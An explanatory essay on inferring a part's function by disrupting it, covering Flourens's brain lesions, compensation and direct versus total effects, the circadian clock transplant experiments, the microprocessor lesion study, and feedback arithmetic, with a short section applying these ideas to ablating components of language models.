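# Localizing functions by perturbation, and why self-regulating systems make it hard

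## How a part's function is inferred by disrupting it

Perturbation experiments are one of the oldest ways to find out what a part of a complex system does. A researcher removes, silences or stimulates the part, or changes its output, and observes how the whole system's behaviour changes. Physiologists have studied brains this way for two centuries. Geneticists do it by deleting genes, and people who study artificial neural networks do it by cancelling the output of some units. The resulting claim, that a certain part performs a certain function, is called a localization. This inference is fairly safe if the rest of the system stays the same. In self-regulating systems, the rest often changes in response, which can make an important part appear to do very little.

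In the early 1820s, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens became the first to base the localization of brain function on experiments. In his most famous experiment, he removed a living pigeon's cerebellum, the ridged structure at the back of the brain underneath the cerebral hemispheres, one layer at a time. *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, a medical journal's news column, described the results in March 1823. After the first slice, the bird was slightly weak and hesitant. By the middle layers it staggered as if drunk, and soon it needed its wings to help it walk. Then it could no longer walk and propped itself on its wings and tail; a push from behind sent it over its own head. After the last slices it could not even prop itself up, and it tumbled about until it landed flat on its back or belly. Throughout the experiment, it saw and heard well and held its head up.

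Flourens, in *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* (published in French in 1824 and in English in 1831), concluded that the cerebellum combines the actions of separate muscles into joint movements such as walking and flying. Much of the support for this conclusion comes from what the pigeon could still do. It saw a threatened blow coming and made every effort to escape, so it still had its senses and its will, and its muscles still contracted. It had lost only the ability to coordinate its movements. Flourens was substantially right, which makes this a useful comparison for cases where the same reasoning goes wrong.

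### The inference in four steps

Written out, the reasoning has four steps, and each needs an assumption of its own.

1. Choose a behaviour and a way of measuring it. This assumes that the chosen category (walking, say, or "intelligence") matches something the system really does as a unit.
2. Disrupt one part. This assumes that the disruption stays inside the part, and that the part's edges are also the edges of something functional.
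3. Measure the deficit, meaning the loss of performance. This assumes that the loss comes from the part's absence and not from shock, swelling or infection.
4. Ascribe the missing contribution to the part. This assumes that everything else works as it did before, so that the difference between before and after is what the part used to supply.

The psychologist Barbara Tizard, in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, summarized the pattern more briefly: a lesion (permanent damage) at X produces a symptom, the symptom reveals damage to some mental trait, and so the trait must be located at X. She pointed out that anyone who reasons this way has already assumed that the mind consists of discrete traits and the brain of independent centres.

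Steps two and three can fail for practical reasons, as they often did in the nineteenth century. The physiologist David Ferrier insisted that the brain's visual centre was in the angular gyrus, a fold well away from its true location in the occipital lobe. Tizard thinks Ferrier had probably cut the fibres that carry visual signals to the occipital lobe without noticing, and that he left some of the lobe behind when he removed it. A change in behaviour that comes from disturbing something other than the target is called an off-target effect. Flourens worried about one in his own work. Removing a bird's cerebral hemispheres also damages the nerves of smell, so a hen might have lost her sense of smell only because of the nerve damage. He therefore operated on another hen, leaving the lower layers to which those nerves attach in place, and watched her for six months without finding any sign that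 she could smell.

The third step caused at least as much trouble. After removing the frontal lobes, some physiologists reported paralysis of the trunk, others paralysis of the head and eye muscles, others inattentiveness, and others no detectable symptoms. They understood little about the stages of recovery and tended to attribute every symptom that appeared just after the operation to the missing tissue.

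Better surgery helps with all of this. It does not help with step four, which can fail when the surgeon has done everything right.

### Locality and transparency

Martha Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, named the fourth step's main assumption locality. It holds that damage has only local effects, so the undamaged components go on working as they did before. She argued that this is probably false in general, because the components of the mind interact and depend on one another's activity. A related assumption, which Alfonso Caramazza called transparency and Eleanor Saffran called subtractivity in the 1980s, is that the damaged system is the normal system minus a piece, with no new structures or strategies added. If that holds, a researcher can work out the piece's contribution by subtraction. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a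 microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, described locality as roughly equating a structure's function with the defects of the damaged brain, but that is the conclusion the two assumptions together are meant to support.

One of Farah's three cases concerned patients who lose their knowledge of living things while keeping much more of their knowledge of tools and furniture. Under the locality assumption, the natural inference is that the brain has a separate store for living things. A network model that Farah built with James McClelland in 1991 had no such store. It held visual knowledge and knowledge of what things are for, and its concepts of living things relied mostly on visual knowledge. Damaging only the visual units impaired the model's knowledge of living things much more than its knowledge of objects. It also impaired what the model could retrieve about the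 uses and habits of living things, because the intact units had lost the support they normally received. Farah claimed that one can still infer the normal architecture from the effects of brain damage using different assumptions, and that the results are more plausible.

Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how her models violate locality at all. The question is fair, because the surviving units in a simulated network of this kind follow the same rules after the damage as before it. Their activity changes because their inputs have changed. Whether locality fails therefore depends on whether "function as before" refers to a unit's rule or to its activity. Step four concerns activity, since the measured behaviour depends on what the surviving parts do.

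### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

Suppose a supermarket has three tills that each serve 20 customers an hour, 60 in all. Each till is a component, a part that someone can disrupt by itself. If the manager closes one, the closure is the perturbation. It is also an ablation, because it removes the till's output entirely. The fall in customers served is the deficit.

How large is the deficit? If the other two cashiers carry on at exactly their old pace, the shop serves 40 an hour and has lost 20. That is the direct effect: the change in output when every other component stays at its normal activity. But the cashiers see the queue growing and speed up to 27 an hour each, so the shop in fact serves 54 and has lost only 6. That is the total effect, the change when the other components are free to respond. The difference, 14 customers an hour, is compensation. With Y for the output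 of the whole system:

- direct effect = Y(part on, rest normal) − Y(part off, rest normal)
- total effect = Y(part on, rest normal) − Y(part off, rest responding)
- compensation = direct effect − total effect, where this is positive

Somebody who sees only the shop's hourly figures will credit the closed till with 6 customers an hour, less than a third of the right number. Compensation breaks both of the assumptions behind step four. Locality fails because the remaining cashiers are working faster than they were. Transparency fails because the shop is now the old shop minus a till plus a burst of extra effort, and no subtraction of before and after will separate the two. (The cashiers are reacting to the queue, a simple kind of feedback.)

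The total effect can also be larger than the direct one. If the other cashiers got their change from the closed till, they slow down, and that adds to the total effect. A till that served no customers and only handed out change would have a direct effect of zero and still matter a good deal. So the direct effect can miss some of a part's function, because it measures only what the part contributes without going through other parts.

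Flourens observed compensation, although he had no word for it. He blinded a hen by removing the tubercula quadrigemina, a pair of midbrain structures on the visual pathway. Within days she was walking with great care and going to her food at the usual hour. If someone had moved it, she searched until she found it. He remarked that the loss of sight had forced her to draw on her other senses. He also shut four pigeons in a room with plenty of food, two without their cerebral hemispheres and two without these midbrain structures. The pigeons without hemispheres starved, while those without the midbrain structures knew where to find their food, chose it and ate it. A researcher who had picked "finds food" as the behaviour in step one would have recorded no deficit in the second pair, and might have concluded that the midbrain structures play no role in feeding.

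His birds also recovered. A young cock that lost the upper half of its cerebellum staggered at first, but was walking normally in little more than a week. A pigeon that lost the central part of both cerebral hemispheres also lost every sign of sense or intelligence, then regained everything in about six days. Flourens denied that the missing tissue ever grew back, so W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* attributes such recoveries to intact regions taking over the work of lost ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but Flourens also recorded that the pigeon's cut hemispheres swelled enormously on the first day, and that the bird began to recover on about the third, when the swelling had nearly gone. Some of the early deficit may therefore have come from remaining tissue that had temporarily stopped working. The behaviour alone cannot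 show whether the total effect shrank because the rest of the brain compensated or because swelling had made it too large at first.

### Removing a part and stimulating it

Removal, cooling and most drugs used for this purpose are inhibitory perturbations, meaning that they lower a part's activity. They test necessity, or whether the behaviour can occur without the part. Excitatory perturbations, usually electrical stimulation, test sufficiency, or whether activity in the part is enough to produce the behaviour, given the state of everything else.

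Stimulating a part and removing it can lead to different conclusions about its function. When Flourens pricked the upper end of the spinal cord or the midbrain, the animal trembled and convulsed. When he pricked the cerebellum, nothing moved, even though a pigeon without a cerebellum cannot stand up. Earlier experimenters had reported convulsions from the cerebellum, but the committee of the French academy that examined Flourens's work supposed that they had unknowingly touched the medulla, just beneath it. The cerebral hemispheres did not respond to pricking either, and for decades physiologists thought that the cortex, their outer layer, was inexcitable. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied a weak current to the front part of a dog's cortex, taking care to avoid bleeding and tearing, which abolish the response. Different points produced different movements, and the same points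 produced the same movements in other dogs. They then removed the excitable area on one side, which interfered with voluntary movement on the opposite side of the body.

Agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either result alone, but each method can mislead. Stimulation can spread beyond its target. Tizard notes that strong currents applied to the frontal lobes tended to excite the motor area as well. Sufficiency is also weak evidence of a part's function. Irritating a nerve is enough to make a muscle contract, but this does not show that the movement is selected in the nerve. Necessity is too strict a test when an animal can compensate for a loss, because the animal may manage a behaviour without a part that normally contributes to it.

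### Which part, and which behaviour

The cerebellum experiment worked partly because Flourens happened to choose a good part of the brain and a good category of function. When he used the same method on the cerebral hemispheres, he got an answer nobody now accepts.

Flourens sliced the hemispheres away gradually and tested the bird as he went. Sight, hearing and the other faculties weakened together until, at a certain depth, they all vanished at once. When a bird recovered, they all returned together. Flourens concluded that perceiving, judging and willing are a single faculty, spread evenly through a single organ. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, who had divided the same tissue into separate organs, objected that Flourens "mutilates all the organs at once". This is a good objection, because if the cortex is made of separate organs, a slice off the top damages many of them and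 the abilities fade together as they would in a uniform organ, so the experiment could not distinguish between the two hypotheses.

Flourens cut from other directions as well as from above. In one pigeon he started with the front of one hemisphere and the top and middle of the other, and in another with the outer and rear parts of both. The result was the same each time, which should count as some evidence against a mosaic. But Tizard is certain that Flourens removed more than the hemispheres, and that infection and swelling spread the damage further, so the direction of the cut may have made little difference to which parts stopped working.

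Flourens's categories were also a problem. Eling and Finger (2019) observe in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* that he still thought in terms of the old general faculties of perception, understanding and will. He inferred nearly all of them from a few behaviours. He concluded that a hen that sat motionless under a heap of corn had lost smell, appetite, memory and volition. A bird in a stupor fails all of those tests for the same reason, so the apparent loss of many faculties may be one deficit counted several times. The translator of the 1831 edition similarly complained that it is hard to know what has happened to the intellect of a chicken that doesn't communicate.

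Researchers can agree on a deficit and still disagree about which function was lost. In Flourens's first experiments, birds without their hemispheres still walked when pushed, flew when thrown into the air and struggled when held. The anatomist Georges Cuvier, who reported on those experiments for the academy's committee, found it hard to believe that the birds did this without feeling anything. He proposed that they still had sensations but could not retain them, which would make the hemispheres the seat of memory. Flourens thought they had no sensations at all. He later kept hens alive for months to settle the matter, and when he described the aimless movements of the last hen, he presented Cuvier's explanation as the alternative to his own.

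Gall had assigned the cerebellum to the reproductive drive. *Where did the motor function of the cerebellum come from?* reports that Flourens's animals without a cerebellum did attempt to mate, but failed because they could not keep their balance. Counting only successful matings would have shown a severe deficit and seemed to support Gall, whereas counting attempts gives evidence against him. The paper also quotes Gall's view that one must know the special functions before drawing any conclusion about where they are. Taken literally, this would make the experiment pointless, but it is partly right, because the experimenter's list of possible functions limits what the experiment can find.

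A century later the American psychologist Karl Lashley gave Flourens's idea of an undivided organ a much better experimental basis, and his theory became the standard opposite of localization. He ran fifty rats through mazes before and after removing pieces of cortex. The impairment grew roughly in proportion to the amount removed (mass action), and it hardly mattered which of the main regions the tissue came from (equipotentiality). He limited the claim to complex abilities, since only damage to the visual cortex disturbed the rats' ability to tell bright from dark. Walter Hunter and Ivan Pavlov argued instead that a rat can find its way by sight, touch or the feel of its own movements, so when a lesion removes some cues, the rat uses the others. Lashley replied that rats still learned mazes after he had removed their eyes or cut the pathways that carry the sense of movement. Tizard judged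 the later evidence conflicting. If Hunter was right, specialised parts were compensating for one another in Lashley's rats, and measuring the total effect of one lesion at a time cannot rule that out.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, so a higher logit for a token makes the model more likely to produce it. When researchers disrupt a component of a language model, they often measure the deficit as a fall in the logit of the correct token.

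For each token in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, called the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token alone. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head collects information from earlier tokens and writes it into the current token's vector. A neuron in the MLP (multilayer perceptron, the other half of each layer) looks at one token's vector only: it responds to some pattern there and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by how strongly it responded. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. Roughly:

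- final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP neurons
- logits = output matrix × rescaled final vector

Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one attention head added and calculate how much that addition alone raised or lowered a given logit. With the final rescaling held fixed, this is the head's direct effect, as in the supermarket till example. But later layers read the same running sum, so removing the head changes their input and may change their outputs too. The observed drop in the logit after the head is removed is therefore the total effect.

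In a language model, researchers can record every component's output on an undisturbed run, then turn one component off while holding the others at their recorded values. This is routine, whereas nobody could hold the rest of a pigeon's brain at its normal activity while removing the cerebellum. Researchers can therefore calculate how a component's direct effect compares with its total effect, which Flourens could only guess at in his birds. The network's weights (the numbers set by training) also stay the same throughout an ordinary ablation experiment, so the network does not heal, and any compensation must happen within a single run from the text to the logits.

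## Deciding what to show: that something performs a function, or that a given part does

A memory deficit can support the modest claim that damage to a region disturbs memory, or the bolder claim that memory is located in that region. People who do lesion experiments have often moved from one claim to the other without noticing. The two claims require different experiments, so it helps to write the claim down before disrupting anything.

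The most modest claim names no part at all. If a house stays at 20°C through a winter of changing weather, something in it regulates the temperature, and anyone can be sure of that without having found the thermostat. (A researcher can test this sort of claim by pushing on a variable and watching whether the system cancels the push.) To say that the box in the hallway is the thermostat is a claim about location, and it needs evidence about the box. Roughly in order of how much they say, the claims run as follows:

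1. Something in the system performs the function. The evidence is that the behaviour continues when the researcher has taken away every outside source that could produce it.
2. This part makes a difference to the function. The evidence is that changing the part changes the behaviour, while a similar change to a neighbouring part does not.
3. The function needs this part, under stated conditions. The evidence is that the function fails without the part in those conditions, and still fails after the system has had time to adjust.
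4. This part performs the operation itself. The evidence is that some specific property of the behaviour follows the part, when no other component could have supplied that property.

The fourth claim can be true when the third is false, because a part can perform an operation that the system could perform without it, as one of the supermarket's tills does.

### Finding the circadian clock

The circadian clock, which gives animals their roughly daily rhythms, is one of the few cases in which biologists have established every claim, from the first to the last.

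Hamsters run in their wheels at night. A hamster with no sense of time could do the same by running whenever it was dark, so researchers keep the animals in constant darkness, at a steady temperature, with food always available. The hamsters still run for part of each day and rest for the remainder. Most animals in constant conditions also drift a little earlier or later each day, which they would not do if they were following an unnoticed cue that repeated exactly every 24 hours, such as the noise of people arriving at work. Mutants provide even better evidence. In 1988 Martin Ralph and Michael Menaker described golden hamsters with a mutation they named tau. In darkness, animals with one copy had a rhythm of about 22 hours and those with two copies about 20, compared with about 24 for normal hamsters. No single outside cue could drive all three rhythms in the same laboratory, so something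 in the hamster keeps time.

This doesn't show where the clock is. The American physiologist Curt Richter spent decades looking for it in rats. He blinded them and removed one hormone-producing gland after another, and the rhythm continued. Of the brain lesions he made, only those in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, abolished the rhythm.

In 1972 two groups narrowed the search by following nerve fibres from the eye. They reasoned that a clock which daylight can reset must receive signals about light. Some of the fibres ended in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, or SCN, a pair of clusters of about 10,000 neurons each, just above where the optic nerves cross. Friedrich Stephan and Irving Zucker destroyed both clusters in rats with an electric current. The rats still drank and ran about, but they permanently lost the daily rhythm in both. Lesions of the nearby medial preoptic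 area did not disrupt the drinking rhythm, so the surgery itself had not caused the loss. Robert Moore and Victor Eichler found that SCN lesions also abolished the daily rise and fall of corticosterone, a stress hormone.

These lesions show that the SCN makes a difference, and that rats need it for a daily rhythm under certain conditions. In 1979 Stephan and other colleagues fed rats without an SCN at one fixed time each day, and the rats became active in the hours before the meal. Some other part of the animal can evidently keep daily time when meals set the schedule. Hamsters without an SCN can also look rhythmic in an ordinary cycle of light and dark, because light directly suppresses their running. The lesions therefore show that the SCN is necessary for daily rhythms of activity when conditions are constant and food is always available.

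The lesions could not show that the SCN is the clock, because destroying a relay has the same effect. In a mechanical clock, cutting the rod that joins the movement to the hands stops the hands, just as smashing the movement does. The researchers could rule out the possibility that the SCN only carried signals about light, because losing it would then be like losing the eyes, and blinded rats keep their rhythm. But the clock might have been elsewhere in the brain, with the SCN relaying its signals to the parts that control drinking and running. The SCN might also have been merely permissive, allowing a clock elsewhere to run without giving it any timing information.

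In the 1980s several laboratories destroyed the SCN in animals and then gave them grafts of fetal hypothalamic tissue containing the SCN, which restored the rhythm. This did not settle whether the SCN generates the rhythm or only relays it, because a new relay would also restore it. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires a donor and a host whose clocks run at different speeds, which the tau mutation made possible. The predictions are as follows, with "host" meaning the animal that has lost its own SCN and received a graft.

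| Experiment | If the SCN keeps time | If a clock elsewhere keeps time and the SCN relays it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the SCN | Rhythm lost | Rhythm lost |
| 24-hour graft into a 24-hour host | Returns at 24 hours | Returns at 24 hours |
| 20-hour graft into a 24-hour host | Returns at 20 hours | Returns at 24 hours |
| 24-hour graft into a 20-hour host | Returns at 24 hours | Returns at 20 hours |

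In *Transplanted suprachiasmatic nucleus determines circadian period*, Ralph, Foster, Davis and colleagues (1990) transplanted the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN) in both directions between hamsters with different circadian periods, after destroying the host's own SCN. The restored rhythm always had the donor's period, whatever the host's genes. If the graft had only relayed signals from a clock elsewhere in the host, the rhythm would have kept the host's period. Menaker and a colleague later destroyed only part of the host's SCN before adding a graft with a different period, and some of those hamsters showed both the host's and the donor's rhythms at once.

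This is much stronger evidence than the lesion result, because a rhythm can disappear for many reasons but very few things could change a hamster's rhythm from 24 hours to 20. The experimenters had also predicted that number in advance. People who edit a language model at the place where it seems to store a fact are attempting a similar test, though their results have been harder to interpret.

The transplants leave some questions open, partly because the grafts also contained tissue from around the SCN. A 1979 experiment helps here. Shin-Ichi Inouye and Hiroshi Kawamura cut around a small island of rat hypothalamus that included the SCN, separating it from the rest of the brain. Nerve cells inside the island kept up a daily rhythm of firing, while the rhythm elsewhere in the brain disappeared. Grafts restore the rhythm of running, but they have failed to restore some hormone rhythms, which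 probably depend on nerve connections that a graft does not rebuild. Many organs, including the liver, also keep their own time for a while without the SCN, although their clocks drift apart. The SCN therefore sets the timing of behaviour but is not the only clock in the animal, and the original observation of rhythms in constant darkness never implied that there was just one.

### The howling radio

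The British psychologist Richard Gregory thought that most lesion experiments fell far short of supporting this kind of conclusion. He first argued this in the late 1950s, at a meeting on the mechanization of thought at the National Physical Laboratory near London, using a radio as his example. Removing a resistor from a radio can make it howl, but nobody who understands radios would say that the resistor's function had been to suppress howling. Yet neurologists of the time reasoned this way about the brain. When damage to part of the cortex released some abnormal activity, they inferred that the missing area had suppressed it.

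The electronics show why this is wrong. An amplifier howls when enough of its output repeatedly leaks back into its input and is amplified again. Several parts, some far apart in the circuit, can cause this when they fail. One might normally set the amplifier's gain, and another might keep two stages from interfering with each other. The remaining circuit produces the howl, which need not correspond to anything that happened in the intact radio. Gregory returned to the example in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, and said that removal leaves a modified total system, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. Locality fails here as it does when compensation hides a loss, except that the removal produces a new symptom.

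Gregory concluded that to interpret the effect of removing a part, one must already know roughly how the machine works. A repairman can learn a lot from a howl because he has the circuit diagram and knows which faults could produce it. Without that knowledge, he would learn only that the part was connected to something. In the interview, Gregory accepts that the old picture, with vision in one place and planning in another, is very broadly correct, but he objects to working out what each bit of the brain does by cutting it out.

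If taken strictly, Gregory's condition would require neurologists to know how the brain works before they make lesions, which they do partly to find that out. Lawrence Weiskrantz, a neuropsychologist who spent much of his career studying the effects of brain lesions in monkeys and people, replied that brains differ from radios, so the difficulties we can't overcome in a radio might be surmountable in a brain. He added that scientists always interpret results, including those of lesion experiments, with the help of hypotheses they may later have to revise.

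I think the first reply is weak, because Gregory's argument needs only that the parts interact, as they do in both brains and radios. A damaged brain often loses one ability and keeps the others, whereas damage to a simple radio tends to ruin the sound whatever the programme, so in this respect the brain is a better subject for lesions. But it is a worse subject in another respect, because it reorganizes itself after damage, unlike a radio with a missing resistor.

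The second reply is much better, and the history of the field supports it. In *From effects to systems in neuropsychology*, Weiskrantz (2017) accepts that when removing a part makes a radio squeak, the part was not simply inhibiting squeaks, but he describes how researchers made progress anyway. Karl Pribram and Mortimer Mishkin found that lesions of a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain, impaired only visual learning and memory, while parietal lesions, higher up, did the same for tasks involving touch. Lashley, whose theory left no room for such specific effects, suggested that the monkeys might merely be paying less visual attention. Weiskrantz thought this a bit weak, but it was a rival hypothesis about the function that further experiments could address.

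Later work also changed the functions that people had ascribed to damaged areas. Patients with damage to the hippocampus appeared to have lost the ability to form memories until psychologists tested them for priming, in which encountering a word or picture makes a person quicker to recognize it later. The patients had retained a good deal, even though they insisted that they remembered nothing. People with damage to the occipital lobe turned out to respond to things they said they could not see, an ability now known as blindsight. In both cases, researchers kept the same location but narrowed its function from "memory" or "sight" to something that involves awareness.

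Lesions can test even an unconfirmed circuit diagram. Psychologists once supposed that information passed through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. Some patients had poor short-term memory and good long-term memory, and others had the reverse. Weiskrantz points out that these cases ruled out the simple serial diagram.

Gregory was therefore right that a single lesion does not reveal a part's function, but wrong if he meant that the diagram has to come first. His condition also includes the word "roughly", and a rough idea can be enough. The people who found the SCN had no circuit diagram of the clock, but they worked out where to cut from the idea that a clock which light can reset must have an input from the eye.

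In *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, Mace (2025) gives two reasons why it remains hard to ascribe functions to parts of brain circuits, even in experiments with modern methods. Researchers lack full control over what their interventions change, and they have too little to narrow down the list of candidate functions. More precise instruments help with the first problem but not the second.

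### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested lesions on a complicated machine that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The chip ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect, which made it possible to simulate every one. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

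Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect on any game, while disabling 1,560 others stopped all three. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is the one responsible for that game.

No transistor has the function of starting Donkey Kong. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and the chip uses those circuits for whatever program it is running. Disabling a transistor stops only one game from starting when that game relies on the circuit in a way that the others happen not to. The deficit is real and repeatable, and the transistor does make a difference to Donkey Kong, but "starting Donkey Kong" is the wrong description of its contribution. Jonas and Kording say the finding probably would not generalize to other games. If so, testing a fourth game would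 mean revising the map of which transistors do what.

The mistake comes from choosing behaviours that each draw on many operations and then treating each behaviour as a single operation. Compensation cannot explain it, because the chip does not regulate itself as a brain does, and its simulated transistors do not heal or learn. Poor technique cannot explain it either, because the simulation is exact and disabling one transistor does not damage its neighbours.

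The results also bear on the double dissociation, a common safeguard in neuropsychology. In a double dissociation, damage to X impairs task A but spares task B, while damage to Y impairs B but spares A. This pattern rules out the explanation that one task is harder than the other and suffers from any damage. It is reasonable evidence that the two tasks rely on independent systems, but Weiskrantz reports that closer argument showed it was not sufficient on its own. The chip is a counterexample. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders form a double dissociation, even though both games run on the same processor, with the same registers and adding circuits.

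The 1,565 transistors whose loss did nothing might serve instructions that none of the games used, or they might matter only after a game has started, since the experiment tested only whether it started. A lesion experiment with three behaviours can reveal little about them. The 1,560 transistors whose loss stops all three games are not much more informative, just as stopping an animal's heart reveals nothing about how its memory works.

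Jonas and Kording partly accept the objection that no sensible neuroscientist would look for the function of a brain by removing single neurons and testing the effect on video games. They say the lesions might have been more meaningful if the chip had been made to perform a single function, such as repeating the same arithmetic operation at every step. They also allow that removing a larger piece, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might crudely separate functions. But they add that behaviours studied in neuroscience have the same flaw as the games, because it is extremely hard to find one that requires only a single aspect of the brain.

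Studying larger pieces of a machine makes it easier to localize a function correctly, but not much easier to understand how the machine works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have suffered hammer blows in different places. She picks out the few with a specific display problem and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display to work properly, but Brown objects that she still does not know how the computer works. Choosing machines with a specific problem let her rule out parts like the power supply, whose loss stops everything. But her method would also have picked out the cable to the screen, because it cannot distinguish the part that makes the picture from the part that carries it. The SCN lesion studies had the same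 problem.

### One part or several

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson name the two kinds of conclusion confused in the chip experiment. In a direct localization, a researcher assigns a whole capacity of the system to one component. In a complex localization, the researcher breaks the capacity down into simpler operations, assigns those to different components, and shows how together they produce the capacity.

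Research on fermentation moved from showing that something performs a function to showing which parts do. In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast turns sugar into alcohol without any living cells. He attributed this to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Over the next few decades, biochemists found that about a dozen enzymes work in series, each carrying out one small chemical change, and that none of them ferments sugar by itself. Removing any one of them can stop alcohol production, so a lesion experiment on yeast juice could have misidentified any of them as zymase.

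Direct localization is still a sensible place to start. It is simple, it gives researchers somewhere to look, and when it is wrong the failure is often informative. Buchner's claim led people to study the juice, where the answer was. A direct localization can also be correct at one level and need breaking down at the next. The SCN does keep time for the hamster's behaviour. But when David Welsh and colleagues grew rat SCN neurons in a dish in 1995, they found that single neurons in the same dish kept daily time independently, with different periods. An ordinary SCN has one period because its cells synchronize one another.

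Bechtel and Richardson also noted that breaking a system down this way works best when each component's behavior depends mostly on what happens inside it. When components constantly adjust to one another, as they often do in regulated systems, a researcher cannot describe what one does without describing the others too.

How can anyone tell which components belong in the account at all? The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which he called mutual manipulability. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if three things hold:

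- the part is physically inside the system that shows the behaviour;
- some intervention on the part's activity changes the behaviour;
- some intervention on the behaviour changes the part's activity.

The second condition covers lesions and stimulation. The third covers experiments that record someone's brain while they do an assigned task. Requiring both excludes some obvious mistakes. A part that becomes active during a task but has no influence on it fails the second condition. A part that supports the whole system in the same way whatever the system is doing fails the third, although in practice it can be hard to say whether a change in blood flow, for example, is specific enough to count.

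The objection concerns the third condition. In the theory of causation that Craver relies on, an intervention on one thing must not change the other by a separate route, or the experimenter cannot tell which change produced which. But a behaviour of the whole consists entirely of what its parts do, so any intervention on the whole is also an intervention on some of its parts. An experimenter cannot make a hamster run, for example, without changing some part of the hamster. The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, who pressed this objection, called such interventions fat-handed, as when someone reaches for one piano key and presses three. If the condition requires an intervention on the whole that does not also intervene on its parts, nobody can meet it.

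Craver accepted much of this. In 2021 he, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich reinterpreted the experiments. On their account, a scientist who shows someone a list of words and records from the hippocampus is changing an input to the mechanism, and that change affects the parts through ordinary causation. A part is then a component of the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between the input and the behaviour. This account avoids the problem with wholes and better describes what experimenters do.

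Passing the test shows that a part is one of the components worth studying, but not which operation it performs. A relay would pass just as a clock would, because both lie on the path between input and output. The SCN would have passed in 1972, before anybody knew whether it kept the time, because light changes its activity and damage to it changes the behaviour. Finding out which operation a part performs requires an experiment in which the candidate operations would produce different results, such as putting a 20-hour graft into a 24-hour host.

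Most of these claims also assume that a part has a single operation. Daniel Burnston (2016), in *A contextualist approach to functional localization in the brain*, argues that it often does not. His main example is MT, an area of visual cortex described in textbooks as the motion area because most of its neurons fire best when something moves in a particular direction. Many of the same neurons also respond to how far away an object is, and what they contribute to seeing depends on the rest of the scene and on the task. A more abstract description, such as "processes visual information", would cover all of this, but it would be true of so many other areas that it would no longer locate a function in any particular one.

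Burnston argues that even if a part's function varies with context, what is learned in one experiment can apply to the next, as long as the claim includes the context. Someone who knows that MT helps to judge direction when dots move across a screen can expect it to do so in similar displays, but has to check before extending the claim to others. This makes localization more laborious and means giving up on a map with one label for each area, but it leaves many claims that an experiment can show to be false.

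The context can include what the animal has learned. Syed Chowdhury and Gregory DeAngelis reported in 2008 that they had trained monkeys to judge whether a noisy pattern of dots was nearer or farther than a reference point. When they temporarily silenced MT with a drug, the monkeys could hardly do the task. They then trained the monkeys to make much finer judgements of depth, and afterwards silencing MT no longer impaired the original coarse judgement. The neurons in MT still responded to depth as before, so the monkeys had most likely come to rely on depth signals from elsewhere. Testing only before or only after the extra training would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about whether MT is necessary for judging depth.

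## Working out what feedback hides

The monkeys in Chowdhury and DeAngelis's experiment needed extra training before they could judge depth without MT, but a regulated system can make up for a lost part without learning anything. In a house with a thermostat and three heaters, the temperature barely drops when one heater fails on an ordinary winter day, because the other two run harder. A short calculation shows how much of the broken heater's contribution this hides, and when that contribution becomes visible again.

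### The arithmetic of a hidden loss

Feedback regulation means sensing how far a variable has moved from its target and acting to reduce the deviation. Engineers call the parts that do the acting effectors. In the house they are the heaters, and in a mammal they include sweat glands and shivering muscles. Suppose a disturbance would push the variable d units from its target if nothing resisted. The regulator pushes back in proportion to whatever deviation, e, is left, and the loop gain, G, is the strength of that push per unit of deviation. The variable settles where:

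- e = d − G × e
- which rearranges to e = d / (1 + G)

If a disturbance of 10 acts on a regulator with three effectors, each with a gain of 3, the loop gain is 9 and the deviation is 10/(1 + 9), or 1. Each effector pushes back by 3 units, so together they cancel 9 of the 10.

Now remove one effector. The loop gain falls to 6 and the deviation rises to 10/7, which is 1.43. It rises so little because a larger deviation drives the two remaining effectors harder, to 4.29 units each instead of 3. If someone held those two at their old output, they would cancel only 6 units between them and the deviation would be 4. The direct effect of the removal is therefore 4 − 1 = 3, exactly what the missing effector used to supply, while the total effect is only 0.43. (A deviation is a fault and not a useful output, so here the effect of a loss is a rise.)

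An experimenter who measures only the regulated variable thus sees a seventh of the part's contribution. The same fraction comes out of the algebra, with g for the gain of the removed effector:

- direct effect = g × d / (1 + G)
- total effect = d / (1 + G − g) − d / (1 + G) = [g × d / (1 + G)] / (1 + G − g)
- so total effect = direct effect / (1 + remaining gain)

The remaining gain is 6, and 3 divided by 7 is 0.43.

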